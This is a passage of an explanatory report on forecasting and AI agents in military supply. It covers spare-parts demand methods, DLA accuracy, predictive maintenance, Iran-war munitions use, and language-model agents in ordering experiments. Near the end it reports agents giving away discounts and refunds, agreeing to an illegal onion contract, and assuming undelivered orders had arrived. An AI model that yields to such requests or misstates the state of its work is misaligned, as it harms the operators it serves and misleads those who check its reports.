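The forecast is also slightly too high on average, because it divides by an estimated interval. If that estimate is 2 months half the time and 4 months the other half, it averages 3 months, so a demand of 3 units should give a forecast of 1 a month. But 3 ÷ 2 and 3 ÷ 4 average 1.125. Aris Syntetos and John Boylan derived a correction that multiplies the forecast by 1 − α/2. Here that factor is 0.9, which lowers the forecast to about 0.98.

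Croston's method updates its forecast only when a new order arrives, so if the Army retires the truck and orders stop, the forecast stays at 1.09 forever. A later variant, TSB, lowers the estimate in every month without an order.

### Reorder points and safety stock

A forecast becomes useful when it tells someone when to buy. The reorder point is the stock level at which the manager places a new order:

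Reorder point = expected demand during the lead time + safety stock

Lead time is the wait between ordering an item and receiving it. According to Bella, it is more than six months for 70 per cent of the items DLA stocks. Over a lead time of exactly six months, the expected demand for alternators is 6 × 0.98, or about 5.9.

Safety stock covers the risk that demand will be higher than expected. The usual formula multiplies the standard deviation of monthly demand, a measure of how much it varies, by the square root of the lead time in months and by a safety factor. The alternator's standard deviation is about 1.5. For a 90 per cent chance of not running out before the order arrives, the safety factor is 1.28, so the safety stock is 1.28 × 1.5 × √6, or about 4.7. Adding the expected demand over the lead time gives a reorder point of 10.6, nearly half of which is safety stock. The manager rounds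 this up to 11. The formula assumes that demand follows a bell curve, which is only roughly true for a part like this.

Why 90 per cent? The answer depends on how much worse it is to have too few than too many. For a single purchase, a standard result in inventory theory is to stock enough to meet demand with this probability:

Cost of being one short ÷ (cost of being one short + cost of having one too many)

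If a missing alternator costs nine times as much as a surplus one, the service level should be 9 ÷ 10, meaning enough stock to cover demand 90 percent of the time. A surplus alternator costs roughly its price, its storage and the space it takes on a truck. A missing one strands a vehicle, and the harm depends on what that vehicle was needed for that day. Somebody has to put a value on that harm, and an agent that picks a service level without being given a value has chosen one itself.

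### Machine learning and pretrained models

Croston's method uses only one item's history. Machine-learning models can learn from thousands of items at once and use other data, such as the age of the vehicles, the season or the maintenance schedule, but rarely ordered parts give them few examples to learn from. LMI's *Forecasting Parts Demand Using Service Data and Machine Learning* (2020) describes a trial on parts for the F/A-18E/F fighter. The consultancy tried a wide range of techniques on maintenance data, but the data were so sparse that the techniques could not improve on DLA's established models.

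Pretrained time-series models may avoid this problem. Developers train one large model on many series, from web traffic to energy use, and users then apply it without further training to forecast a new series from its past values. On GIFT-Eval, a general benchmark, three such models beat every statistical and neural method they were compared with across 97 tasks, according to *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026).

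Little of that benchmark resembles demand for spare parts such as alternators. Test data that the models have never seen in training is also hard to find. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, avoided the second problem by generating their own data. Among other patterns, they simulated 800 intermittent series in which each period had a 30 per cent chance of a demand. They then compared TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, with older methods on forecasts 12 periods ahead.

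The main error measure, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), divides a method's average absolute error by that of a naive forecast that repeats the previous value, so lower scores are better. TimesFM-3 scored between 0.68 and 0.78, depending on the length of the history, while the Syntetos-Boylan version of Croston's method scored between 0.92 and 1.03. A forecast of zero for every period beat both, scoring between 0.67 and 0.72.

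A supply manager who used the zero forecast would never order anything. That forecast scores best because about 70 per cent of the periods have no demand, and the average miss is smallest for a forecast at or near the median, or middle value, which is zero. TimesFM-3's standard output is close to the median. When Ebrahim and colleagues squared the errors, which gives large misses more weight, the Syntetos-Boylan method did better. When they used the mean of TimesFM-3's predicted range instead of its median, the model matched the Syntetos-Boylan method and a simple average of past demand. Four other pretrained models behaved similarly.

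The simulated demands were independent of each other, which is the best case for simple averages. For real parts with trends in demand or linked failures, a pretrained model might detect patterns that an average misses.

### Low error and poor service

In *Accuracy Is Not Service*, Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026) tested 38 forecasting methods on a Singapore spare-parts operation, replaying 20,330 actual orders for 41 fleets of equipment. An order counted as filled only if every part in it was in stock. The forecasts all went into the same stock formula, with a six-month lead time, so differences in service came from the forecasts.

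| Method | Forecast error | Orders filled | Stock held, compared with the naive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 0.80 | 56% | 0.96 |
| TimesFM (pretrained) | 1.04 | 54% | 0.37 |
| Naive (repeats the last month) | 1.15 | 63% | 1.00 |
| TSB | 1.51 | 79% | 1.22 |
| Croston | 3.38 | 86% | 1.42 |

The error measure is a variant of MASE, calculated on total demand over six months. Across all 38 methods, greater accuracy tended to go with fewer filled orders, with a rank correlation of −0.56. Croston's method overestimates demand in the quiet months, and the excess acts as hidden safety stock. TimesFM tended to underestimate demand.

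The methods that filled more orders mostly did so by holding more stock. A manager could buy that stock deliberately, so the result doesn't mean that bad forecasts are good for an army. When Chin and colleagues gave each method the safety factor that minimised its costs, the correlation shrank to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the gap remained, however. Even with the largest safety factor tested, TimesFM and the weighted moving average filled no more than 63 per cent of orders.

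A second dataset may be the most useful for armed forces. It is a public set of spare-parts records from Britain's Royal Air Force, in which 90 per cent of the months have no demand. A machine-learning model had the lowest error on this dataset, at 0.94, followed by pretrained models at about 1.05, while Croston's method scored 8.06. The tendency for accurate methods to give worse service was much weaker, at −0.17. The ranking of methods therefore depends on the stock and on the measure, so a force would do better to replay its own past orders through each method and compare the unfilled orders and the cost of the stock than to adopt the method that won someone else's benchmark.

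Chin and colleagues also showed that a simple change can matter more than retraining. Chronos-2, a pretrained model from Amazon, rescales each series around its average, which for these parts is close to zero. When they centred each series on the average of only the months with demand, the model's error went up, but the share of orders filled rose from 54 to 63 per cent.

### What an agent adds

An agent can use these forecasting models as tools and choose between them. In *TimeSeriesScientist* (2025), one agent inspects and cleans the data, a second narrows down the possible methods, a third fits and tests them, and a fourth writes a report. *TimeCopilot* (2025) describes a similar system, which tests candidate models on past data, picks one and explains the choice in plain language. This could save a lot of work for an agency with millions of items and few analysts. But the agent must be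 given the right goal. If it is told to minimise the average miss on the ten months of alternator data, for example, it should choose to forecast zero.

An agent can also use the operations plan, as in the earlier example of the battalion's road move. Suppose the forecast covers alternators for 40 trucks, and the plan sends another 40 to the same area and doubles every truck's mileage. The agent can raise the forecast fourfold, from 0.98 to about 3.9 alternators a month, before the trucks arrive. This assumes that alternators fail in proportion to distance driven, which may be wrong if most of them fail from age or heat.

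An agent should be able to explain why its forecast changed, so that a supply officer can check the reasons. "The forecast rose from 1 to 4 because 40 more trucks are arriving and planned mileage doubles" gives the officer two facts and one assumption to check, and the officer can adjust the figure by hand. If the agent writes only that "demand is expected to increase due to operational factors", the officer has nothing to check. The explanation is also more useful if the agent saves its inputs, so that someone can change the mileage and run the forecast again.

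The agent should probably leave the calculations to a forecasting program. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) has a language model interpret written context while a pretrained time-series model makes the forecast, and compares this with asking language models for the forecast directly. In a few of the tests, asking directly produced error scores in the hundreds, while a more structured language-model method scored below 1. A planner would notice an error that large on a single chart but could easily miss it among forecasts for 50,000 items.

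Researchers have started to build tests for this kind of work, such as *TemporalBench* (2026), which includes forecasts that must account for upcoming events. There is still no public evidence that an agent forecasts military demand better than a good statistical program. In *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* (Aguirre, January 2026), an Army officer writes that AI models simulate consumption in amphibious operations and so let planners place supplies in advance "with precision", but she gives no measurements. Olsen imagines a screen that shows a commander that Bravo Company will need fuel in 18 hours and recommends where to put it. The command system meant to do this was still a prototype at the time.

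### Forecast accuracy at the Defense Logistics Agency

DLA's existing forecasts are easy to beat. Bella reports that in fiscal year 2024, simply using past demand as the forecast was 50 per cent accurate, three points better than the agency's published forecast. He does not define accuracy, but the comparison holds as long as both figures use the same measure. The work done to turn the raw history into the published forecast therefore made the result slightly worse. The forecasts also run 15 per cent too high. At any time, the agency has planned adequately for about 60 per cent of its items, and has too much stock of 20 per cent and too little of the other 20 per cent.

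The armed services know what they intend to repair, but the forecasts they send the agency improve on its statistical forecast only 25 per cent of the time, according to Bella. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Reliability of Army Spare Parts Forecasts* (2023) found that one set of these, the Army's forecasts for planned depot repairs, averaged 20 per cent accuracy in fiscal year 2021. The Army overstated its need for some parts by $202 million and ordered $148 million of other parts that it had not forecast. Accuracy for all the services together was also 20 per cent, so an AI agent that relies on their repair plans may make large errors too.

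Some of the irregularity in demand comes from how units order. Bella gives the example of an item that the Army uses at a rate of ten a week but orders from DLA in one batch of 130 each quarter. DLA then sees no demand for three months followed by a spike, although the Army's use is steady. Supply managers call this the bullwhip effect, because small changes in demand at the user's end become large ones further up the supply chain. The remedy is to share the weekly figures. The Army began doing this for Bradley fighting vehicle parts, and in simulations forecast accuracy rose by 8 per cent for fast-moving items. Accuracy did not improve for almost 80 per cent of items, presumably because demand for them really is rare.

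Machine learning has brought modest gains in the agency's trials. In a 2019 research project, a neural network combined several forecasting methods for a sample of 50,000 items. It raised average accuracy by 3.5 per cent and cut the cost of over-forecasting by $102 million, in simulation. The agency restarted the project in July 2025 with better computers and more data. If the gain means 3.5 percentage points and applies to today's forecasts, it would make them about as accurate as assuming that past demand will repeat.

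The trial that went furthest predicted lead times instead of demand. A model trained on ten years of purchases estimated when suppliers would deliver, and the agency expected it to reduce the average error by 32 days. In March 2025 the planners changed 165,000 lead times based on its estimates. More accurate lead times may help as much as a better demand forecast, because the reorder point depends on both. Planners did not accept every recommendation, and Bella describes late-night phone calls to win agreement. He gives no figures on whether fewer orders went unfilled afterwards.

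### Predictive maintenance

Predictive maintenance forecasts failures one machine at a time. Sensors record signs of wear, such as vibration, temperature or metal particles in the oil. A model compares these readings with those that came before past failures and estimates the chance that a part will fail within a set period, such as the next month. If the chance is high enough, mechanics replace the part during a planned stop, and the supply system gets advance notice of the need for a new one.

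How accurate a failure forecast needs to be depends on false alarms, which are common because most parts don't fail in any given month. If 10 trucks in a fleet of 1,000 will lose an alternator next month, a model that predicts 80 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy parts will raise 8 correct warnings and about 50 false ones. Mechanics who act on every warning will replace about 58 alternators to prevent 8 breakdowns. That could be worthwhile for trucks about to enter a combat zone but wasteful for trucks parked at home.

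The Pentagon issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, the services had started pilot projects but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts, according to *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Officials told the auditors that wider use of predictive maintenance could reduce unplanned repairs, and gave examples where it may have prevented accidents on Apache helicopters and F/A-18 fighters. They acknowledged that these examples came from limited experience and that the services generally had no measures to evaluate the results.

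The DoD Inspector General found the same gap. *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) was originally meant to check whether selected strategies had met their goals for cost and availability. During planning, the auditors discovered that the services had not fully implemented the strategies, so they had to change the audit's purpose.

GAO made 16 recommendations, and seven were still open by January 2026. Six of those seven ask the Army, the Marine Corps and the Air Force to set measurable goals or monitor results. The Navy has done both for its ships and aircraft and now tracks measures such as maintenance hours per flight hour, so it may be the first to show whether predictive maintenance works at scale. In May 2026, GAO's Diana Maurer said that parts shortages and maintenance delays had reduced the share of US weapon systems fit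 for their missions, as reported in *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026). Those declines have several causes, including a lack of trained mechanics, so they don't show whether predictive maintenance works.

The research organisation RAND ran one of the few controlled comparisons between AI and an existing forecasting method. US Air Force units deploy with packages of spares meant to last 30 days, and the Air Force chooses the contents with software that assumes a probability distribution for each part's failures. Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, built machine-learning models for the A-10C attack aircraft and tested them on historical data. The current method predicted demand for many parts poorly, and the AI model was more accurate and much more cost-effective.

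But when Zhang and colleagues updated the existing method with recent data, it performed nearly as well as the AI model. Much of the improvement therefore came from using recent data, which the Air Force could have done without AI. The main difficulty was getting the data, because staff had to extract the records by hand through nested menus and then clean them. Zhang and colleagues considered this impractical beyond a proof of concept. They also advised the Air Force to use AI only to predict failures, and to keep using its existing optimisation software to decide which parts go to which base, because dividing the failures among many bases would leave too few at each one for AI to learn from.

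### Can peacetime records predict a war?

There is a reasonable case that peacetime data can be used to forecast wartime demand for fuel and spare parts. A truck's engine burns about the same amount of fuel per hour in war as on exercise, and a bearing wears out after about the same number of turns. Planners who know these rates from peacetime need only multiply them by the higher level of wartime activity. Equipment readiness does not necessarily fall in war, either. In the 1991 Gulf War, the share of deployed US fighter aircraft fit to fly was above peacetime levels, though it fell as the war went on, according to a RAND study of the campaign.

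The argument works for consumption that depends on a force's own activity, as long as planners also know how active its units will be. It is much weaker for consumption that depends on the enemy. For example, training records are little help in estimating how many interceptors a force will fire, because that depends on how many missiles and drones the enemy launches.

US forces used more munitions in the 2026 war with Iran than any peacetime year would have suggested. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimates that they fired more than 1,000 Patriot interceptors and hundreds of other missile-defence interceptors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Munitions Used vs. Iran Will Take Years to Replace*. Spending on munitions reached $22.3 billion between 28 February and 30 June, according to Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war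 has led to munitions shortfall* (2026).

Planners relying on records from the first week of the Iran war would have made the opposite error and forecast too high. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* estimates that the war cost $11.3 billion in its first six days and $16.5 billion by day 12. The average daily cost fell from about $1.9 billion in the first six days to under $0.9 billion in the next six. Extending the initial rate would have put the total at $22.6 billion on day 12, 37 per cent too high. US forces were shifting to cheaper munitions and Iran was launching far fewer missiles and drones, according to The Fiscal Times' *How Much Is the Iran War Costing the US?* (2026). A forecasting model that uses only past consumption data would have no information about either change.

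Cost is only a rough measure of physical consumption, but the count of Tomahawk cruise missiles follows a similar course. The prewar stock was about 3,100, and CSIS estimated that the first six days would reduce it to about 2,700. That implies the use of roughly 400 missiles, or 67 a day. At that rate, the Navy would have used about 2,000 in a month. A tally in Air & Space Forces Magazine from at least a month into the war put the number used at around 1,000.

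The resulting shortage does not by itself prove that the forecasts were bad, because planners can predict a war's consumption correctly and a government can still decide to buy less than they forecast. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran*, President Trump said in September 2026 that the country had more munitions than it could think of using, while the Pentagon's inspector general reported "strategic inventory shortfalls". *The American Military's Center of Gravity*, by the spending watchdog POGO, argues that both were partly right, because the United States had enough munitions for this campaign but drew its stocks down to fight it.

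One of the three ways forecasters deal with wartime demand is to simulate the war instead of extrapolating from peacetime demand. Planners describe several ways the fighting might go and calculate the consumption in each. The 60 armoured vehicles, for example, would use 7,200, 12,000 or 19,200 gallons in a day with 6, 10 or 16 hours of movement. An agent could run thousands of such variations on a whole plan overnight. Defense and Munitions' *United States Air Force (USAF) Air Mobility Command (AMC)* describes a simulation of spares for C-17 transport aircraft in high-tempo operations in the Indo-Pacific, in which new spares packages improved the rate of completed missions by more than 20 per cent. The figure comes from the software vendor's own model, so it shows what the packages would achieve if the war matched the model's assumptions.

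Forecasters can also give a range. Unlike "12,000 gallons", "between 7,000 and 19,000 gallons" shows how uncertain the forecast is, which gives the commander a reason to keep a reserve. But the range also comes from past data or from assumptions. In simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, TimesFM-3's 80 per cent ranges contained the true value 80 to 83 per cent of the time on average, very close to the target, but the figure varied from 58 to 92 per cent between kinds of series. No method can forecast a break that comes after its data end, as the start of a war usually does, so the team placed every sudden jump in demand inside the data given to the models.

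The remaining option is to update forecasts quickly. Zhang and colleagues argue that regular retraining can keep a model adapted during a war, although they also say that AI cannot make up for the scarcity of wartime data. How fast a forecast adapts depends on its settings. If war raises demand for the alternator to nine every month, then after six months Croston's method with a smoothing constant of 0.2 will still forecast only about 4.8 a month. With a constant of 0.5 the forecast reaches 8.6, but in peacetime the same setting makes it change sharply after every order. An agent could help by raising the constant when the operations plan changes, before the new orders come in.

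Updating a forecast is most useful where supply can respond quickly. If a fuel forecast is wrong on Monday, staff can correct it by Wednesday and redirect the tankers. If an alternator has a six-month lead time, a corrected forecast helps staff move existing stock to the right place, but it doesn't make new parts arrive sooner. According to POGO, replacing the munitions fired at Iran takes between four and seven years. Someone therefore has to decide in peacetime how large a war to stock such munitions for, because a later forecast cannot correct that decision in time.

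## Turning a forecast into a supply plan

Before supplies can move, someone has to compare the forecast with the stock, decide how much to send and by which route, write an order and release it. Agents can help with all of these steps, but their mistakes matter more in the steps closer to shipment.

Suppose an artillery battalion with 18 guns is about to support an attack. A forecasting system estimates that each gun will fire 100 rounds a day. A recommending system compares that figure with the stock and proposes sending 1,500 rounds from the nearest ammunition point. A drafting system fills in the shell type, quantity, place and time on the order but does not send it. An executing system submits the order, and soldiers start loading trucks.

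One agent can do all four jobs. A single permission may determine whether it only drafts orders or also executes them, because a program that can fill in a form can usually send it too. A claim that an agent "plans resupply" could mean either.

### Ammunition for the guns

In a CSET study, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco work through the resupply of US Army artillery in four steps. They chose this example because targeting has become much faster, and guns that receive targets sooner also run out of ammunition sooner unless resupply keeps up. Using the Maven Smart System, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps needs about 20 people for targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003.

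| Step | How staff do it now | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Estimate needs from the pace of operations, the planned targets and the enemy situation | Calculate needs from the target lists already in Maven |
| Status | Collect LOGSTATs from the firing units | Feed digital reports into Maven and compare them with the planned fires |
| Order | Check the units' figures, find out what each supply point has, and write the order by hand | Keep a draft order up to date as guns fire and plans change |
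| Distribution | Arrange trucks and routes with the supply points, the receiving units and the commanders whose areas the convoys will cross | Produce a delivery plan in minutes from a live map of routes and threats |

At the order step, the software would hold the draft for review and send it only when the appropriate commander decides to. The study does not describe a separate approval for the distribution plan, although that plan commits trucks and drivers and sends them through other commanders' areas. An army that built the system would have to decide whether approving the order also authorizes the convoy.

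The proposed system did not exist in July 2026, though Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco thought some of its parts might be in development. They hope it will bring savings like those in targeting, but nobody has tested this on ammunition. They also concede that the parcel companies they use as a model don't deliver off-road or in a war zone.

### Five trucks or eight

In this invented example, the battalion commander wants enough ammunition for three days, and each truck carries 300 rounds.

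- Requirement: 18 guns × 100 rounds a day × 3 days = 5,400 rounds
- Available: 2,900 on hand + 1,000 in transit = 3,900 rounds
- Shortfall: 5,400 − 3,900 = 1,500 rounds, or five trucks

Now suppose the stock report is a day old and only 3,000 rounds remain. The shortfall is then 2,400 rounds, which takes eight trucks to carry. If the commander releases the order for five, the battalion will have 4,500 rounds in all. At 1,800 rounds a day, the guns will run out of ammunition halfway through the third day.

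A draft order that updates itself would correct the figure as soon as a new count arrived. Until then it could be more misleading than a static one, because a screen marked "updated one minute ago" looks current even if the batteries last counted their shells yesterday. The draft should therefore show the age of the stock count next to the number of trucks.

It should also show which assumptions would change the answer. The 1,000 rounds in transit count only if they arrive within the three days. If the enemy destroys that convoy, the shortfall rises to 2,500 rounds even with an accurate stock report, and the battalion needs nine trucks. A commander who sees "five trucks, or nine if tonight's convoy fails" might send a few extra trucks. If only six are available, someone has to choose between a second trip and rationing the guns.

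### Language models and optimisation programs

Subtraction is enough for one battalion, but a corps has many firing units, several ammunition points and a limited number of trucks, and each choice affects the others. Planners have long used optimisation programs, also called solvers, for such problems. The user states what to decide, what to minimise and which limits to respect, and the solver searches for the best plan within those limits.

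Suppose the eight truckloads can come from two places. The near ammunition point is a 4-hour round trip but has only 900 rounds. The far one is a 10-hour round trip and has plenty. If *n* and *f* are the numbers of loads from the near and far points, the problem is:

- Minimise truck-hours: 4*n* + 10*f*
- Deliver enough: 300*n* + 300*f* ≥ 2,400
- Respect the near stock: 300*n* ≤ 900
- *n* and *f* are whole numbers, zero or more

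The best plan is three loads from the near point and five from the far one, which takes 62 truck-hours. A solver can prove that no other plan within these limits takes fewer. But if someone leaves out the limit on the near stock, the solver's plan will send all eight trucks to the near point, where there will be nothing for five of them to load. And if drones are attacking the far road, minimising truck-hours may be the wrong goal.

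Most of the difficulty lies in stating the problem, and a language model can help with this. It can turn an instruction such as "keep the guns firing until Thursday night, and stay off the bridge" into constraints, prompt the user for missing information, run the solver and explain the result.

*Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (Duan, Hu and Jiang, 2026) describes a system like this built for small businesses. One agent questions the manager, fills in a table of costs, delays and limits, and marks whatever is still undefined. Established algorithms then compute an ordering policy, and another agent explains it in plain language. One of the questions is whether customers wait for an out-of-stock item or go elsewhere. Artillery planners face a similar question, because some fire missions can wait for tomorrow's shells and others are pointless by then.

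In tests with simulated managers, the system's inventory costs were 32.1 per cent lower than those of GPT-4o, which questioned the same managers and worked out the orders itself. GPT-4o did no better when Duan and colleagues gave it all the correct figures, so its weakness was in the calculation. The gap widened with longer delivery times and higher penalties for running out, both common in military supply. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones calculate much better. They can also write and run their own solver code, which creates the same division of labour.

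The Defense Logistics Agency's preference for deterministic models supports the same conclusion. GovCIO Media reports that the agency looked at tools such as ChatGPT but decided it needed something more accurate for its main logistics work. A deterministic program is easier to test and audit, but an outdated stock count can still make it order the wrong number of trucks every time it runs.

There is a reasonable case for letting the language model plan directly. A solver can use only what someone has put into numbers in advance, so it cannot take account of a message that the harbourmaster expects trouble on Friday. A language model can read the message and change the order at once, which would be valuable in a war, when the situation may not fit any formula that planners prepared. Experiments can test whether it changes the order by the right amount.

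### Agents in the Beer Game

Many of these experiments use the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week every player orders from the next company up the chain, and pays for surplus stock and unfilled orders. Deliveries take time, and only the retailer sees what customers want. Human players tend to overlook goods already on the way and order too much, which produces the bullwhip effect.

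In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language-model agents and compared them with more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Average costs were 33 per cent lower than the students' with GPT-5 mini and 77 per cent lower with Qwen-3 4B, a small open-weight model. With a budget limit and better information, the best agents had costs 80 per cent lower.

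This is the best evidence for letting a model plan directly, but human players are a weak baseline in this game. Earlier studies found that experienced managers and students do about equally badly. An armed force that already owns inventory software needs to know whether an agent can beat a formula.

Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested this with four recent models. In their supply chain game, goods pass through a port between the factory and an importer, and customers buy four units a day on average. On day 11, a warning gives a 50 per cent chance that a typhoon will close the port for three days. On day 15, the probability rises to 70 per cent or falls to 30. The study mainly compares the models with an "order-up-to" formula, which each day orders just enough to bring the stock, including goods on the way, back to a fixed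 target.

When a warning arrives, the formula raises the importer's target by the expected loss of supply. With a 50 per cent chance of losing three days' deliveries, at 4 units a day, the increase is 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units. Joo, Cheon and Lee also included a rule that imitates how people play. The table shows costs over 40 days, averaged over ten sequences of customer demand.

| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Extra units ordered when the risk rises to 70% | Change in expected cost from having the warning |
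|---|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to formula | 593 | 14.0 | −2 |
| Rule imitating people | 1,284 | 8.6 | −6 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 12.5 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 25.7 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 46.8 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 33.1 | +169 |

In normal weather, the agents' costs were 18 to 52 per cent lower than those of the imitation of human players, but 4 to 77 per cent higher than the formula's. An agent can therefore outperform an imitation of human players and still be a poor replacement for software that planners have had for decades.

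The warning raised the average cost of every agent-run chain, although with only ten demand sequences, the increase was statistically clear for just the two Claude models. Three of the four models ordered far too much. Even their retailers and wholesalers, which don't receive goods directly through the port, stocked up. This can drain the importer's stock before the port closes. Similarly, if every battalion heard that a port was under threat and ordered extra fuel, they could empty the depot that was supposed to supply them all during the closure.

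Joo and colleagues ran the models at a low reasoning setting and gave them no tools for calculation, so agents with a better set-up might do well. The warnings in their study also came with a probability. Real warnings are often vaguer, and a formula can't use them until someone has turned the words into numbers. An agent could do this, for example by reading an intelligence report and proposing a 50 per cent chance of a three-day closure. The formula would then calculate the size of the order. A planner could challenge the 50 per cent estimate more easily than an order for 47 extra units.

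### Same inputs, different orders

The agents' decisions vary more than their average costs show. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues ran each model through 30 identical games. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst game cost 8,644. The spread between games (the standard deviation) was 26 per cent of the average for Qwen-3 4B, 45 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 52 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. Small differences in early orders changed everyone's stock and therefore their later orders, and the differences grew towards the factory.

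Asking the model the same question many times and taking the most frequent answer is a common remedy, but it failed here even with 100 answers for each order. Long and colleagues conclude that the models have no stable ordering policy, so taking more samples repeats the same errors, such as overreacting to unfilled orders.

Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, saw even larger swings in a 12-round game with three small models. The factory's orders varied 7 times as much as customer demand in one run and 113 times as much in another, with the same game, model and customers. A fire at the supplier seemed to make the model's ordering much more erratic in one set of runs but to make almost no difference in the other set. If a force tests an agent in three exercises and gets good results, they may therefore be due to luck.

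In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), teams of identical agents also amplified demand along the supply chain, but their orders were much steadier than those of human players in earlier studies. The instability probably depends on the model and the rules of the game.

Amar also found that her program recorded an order of zero when a call to a model failed. This happened in 22 of one model's 288 decisions in the first round of games, because the model reached its output limit before finishing its answer. After she tripled the limit, seven calls still failed, all because the model used the entire limit on hidden reasoning. In a depot's records, an order of zero from a failed agent would look the same as a sensible decision to order nothing, so the software should record the failure separately and alert someone.

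Long and colleagues found that a hard budget for each agent cut total costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, because it stopped panic orders. In a war, however, the same limit could block a large order that is correct. For example, a battalion's agent limited to 1,500 rounds per order couldn't request the 2,400 that the guns need.

Extra training worked better. Long and colleagues ran Qwen-3 4B through many simulated games and adjusted the model towards the decisions that had led to lower costs. Its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, its cost in the worst of 30 games from 2,847 to 1,353, and the spread of costs from 26 to 13 per cent. These gains required one model to learn from all four companies' experience. When each company's agent trained separately on its own costs, extreme orders remained. To get the same benefit, an armed force would have to pool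 data across organisations that now keep separate records, and build a simulator that resembles the war it expects.

Every model did better when it was given current customer demand. But when the stronger models also received five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how much demand varied, they did worse than with current demand alone. Developers of a military planning agent would have to test which data to give it rather than connect every available source.

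### Months of small decisions

A planner in a real headquarters also has to keep track of stock, money and promises for months. AI agents did this poorly in early tests. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine, and even the best model of the time failed in some runs. An agent would typically assume that an order had arrived before it had, then turn to irrelevant tasks or give up. This often happened long after its memory had filled up, so running out of memory was not the direct cause.

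Newer models still have trouble with a larger version of the task. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives one agent 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan for 180 simulated days. The agent chooses products and prices, orders stock three days ahead, and pays for each visit to refill a machine. It can query its records and keep notes. The simulation draws on six months of a real vending company's sales.

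Four of the five models did worse than a rule-based program, although all five ran at their highest reasoning setting. Agents proposed infeasible actions, tied up too much money in stock, and were slow to improve their rules from experience. The task partly resembles military distribution, because goods in a depot are useless until someone pays to move them forward. Unlike a military planner, the agent had to discover what customers wanted by trial and error, and could optimize for a single sum of money.

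Agents have also run real shops. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent, based on the company's Claude models, that ran small vending operations in its offices. The first version lost money, but loss-making weeks largely stopped in later versions, which had newer models, better tools and stricter procedures. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. The agent had no access to a payment system, so a person still checked every purchase.

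Anthropic also added a manager agent to stop the first agent from giving away discounts. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. They were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a later date for a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. A solver would have made the same mistake unless someone had entered the law as a constraint, and military purchasing has many more such rules.

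These experiments are civilian and mostly simulated, and better models may change the results within months. For now, they suggest a narrow role for the language model in routine supply. It can read the situation and set up the problem, while a tested program calculates the quantities. Having the model write the plan itself makes more sense when no suitable formula exists and a rough plan is needed too soon to wait for a good one.

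### Planning software in the armed forces

The Pentagon says it wants AI to make recommendations to commanders. Robert Mantz, who oversees its research on contested logistics, wants planning tools that give a commander the data to decide whether supplies can support the next move, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looks to AI, other tech to help tackle contested logistics challenges* (2026).

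Gallatin AI's Navigator software overlaps with parts of the CSET proposal. In June 2026 the US Army's III Armored Corps hired the company, founded in 2024, to supply Navigator for 18 months, according to Defence Blog's *Gallatin AI wins US Army contract for contested logistics software* (2026). Navigator runs inside Maven, where it maps supplies across the corps, forecasts consumption of everything from fuel to spare parts, and connects to the simulations staffs use to rehearse operations. The company says planners use it to develop and stress-test options with the corps's sustainment command before anyone commits resources.

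Nearly all of this information comes from Gallatin, and the contract announcement contains no results. The corps will try the software in a series of exercises, which could produce useful evidence if the staff record Navigator's forecasts and compare them with what the units used. However, an exercise can't reproduce wartime demand for ammunition.

Outside the United States, the best-known military decision support systems are mostly used for targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments with both strategic and tactical systems. Their argument about American artillery should also apply to these forces, since faster targeting uses up ammunition faster in any army. NATO's LOGFAS suite includes tools for planning movements and sustainment, but they are conventional software that predates language models.

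In the Pacific, the US Marine Corps is testing what its supplier, Tagup, calls a "logistics decision engine". To check whether a deployed unit has what it needs, a Marine planner currently has to search several databases and build a spreadsheet, according to Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026). Tagup's platform, Manifest, combines maintenance and stock records with data on more than 4 million vendors and 16 million parts. Users can ask it questions in plain language through an assistant called Argus.

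A few Marine units already use Manifest. The new trial is for the whole Pacific theatre. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, wants to see whether the software can gather the data and compare several plans by readiness, cost and risk. Gathering the data alone can currently take several days, and the command hopes to get the whole comparison in hours or less. Defense One doesn't explain how Manifest calculates its options, so it is unclear whether a language model does any of the planning or only answers questions about the results.

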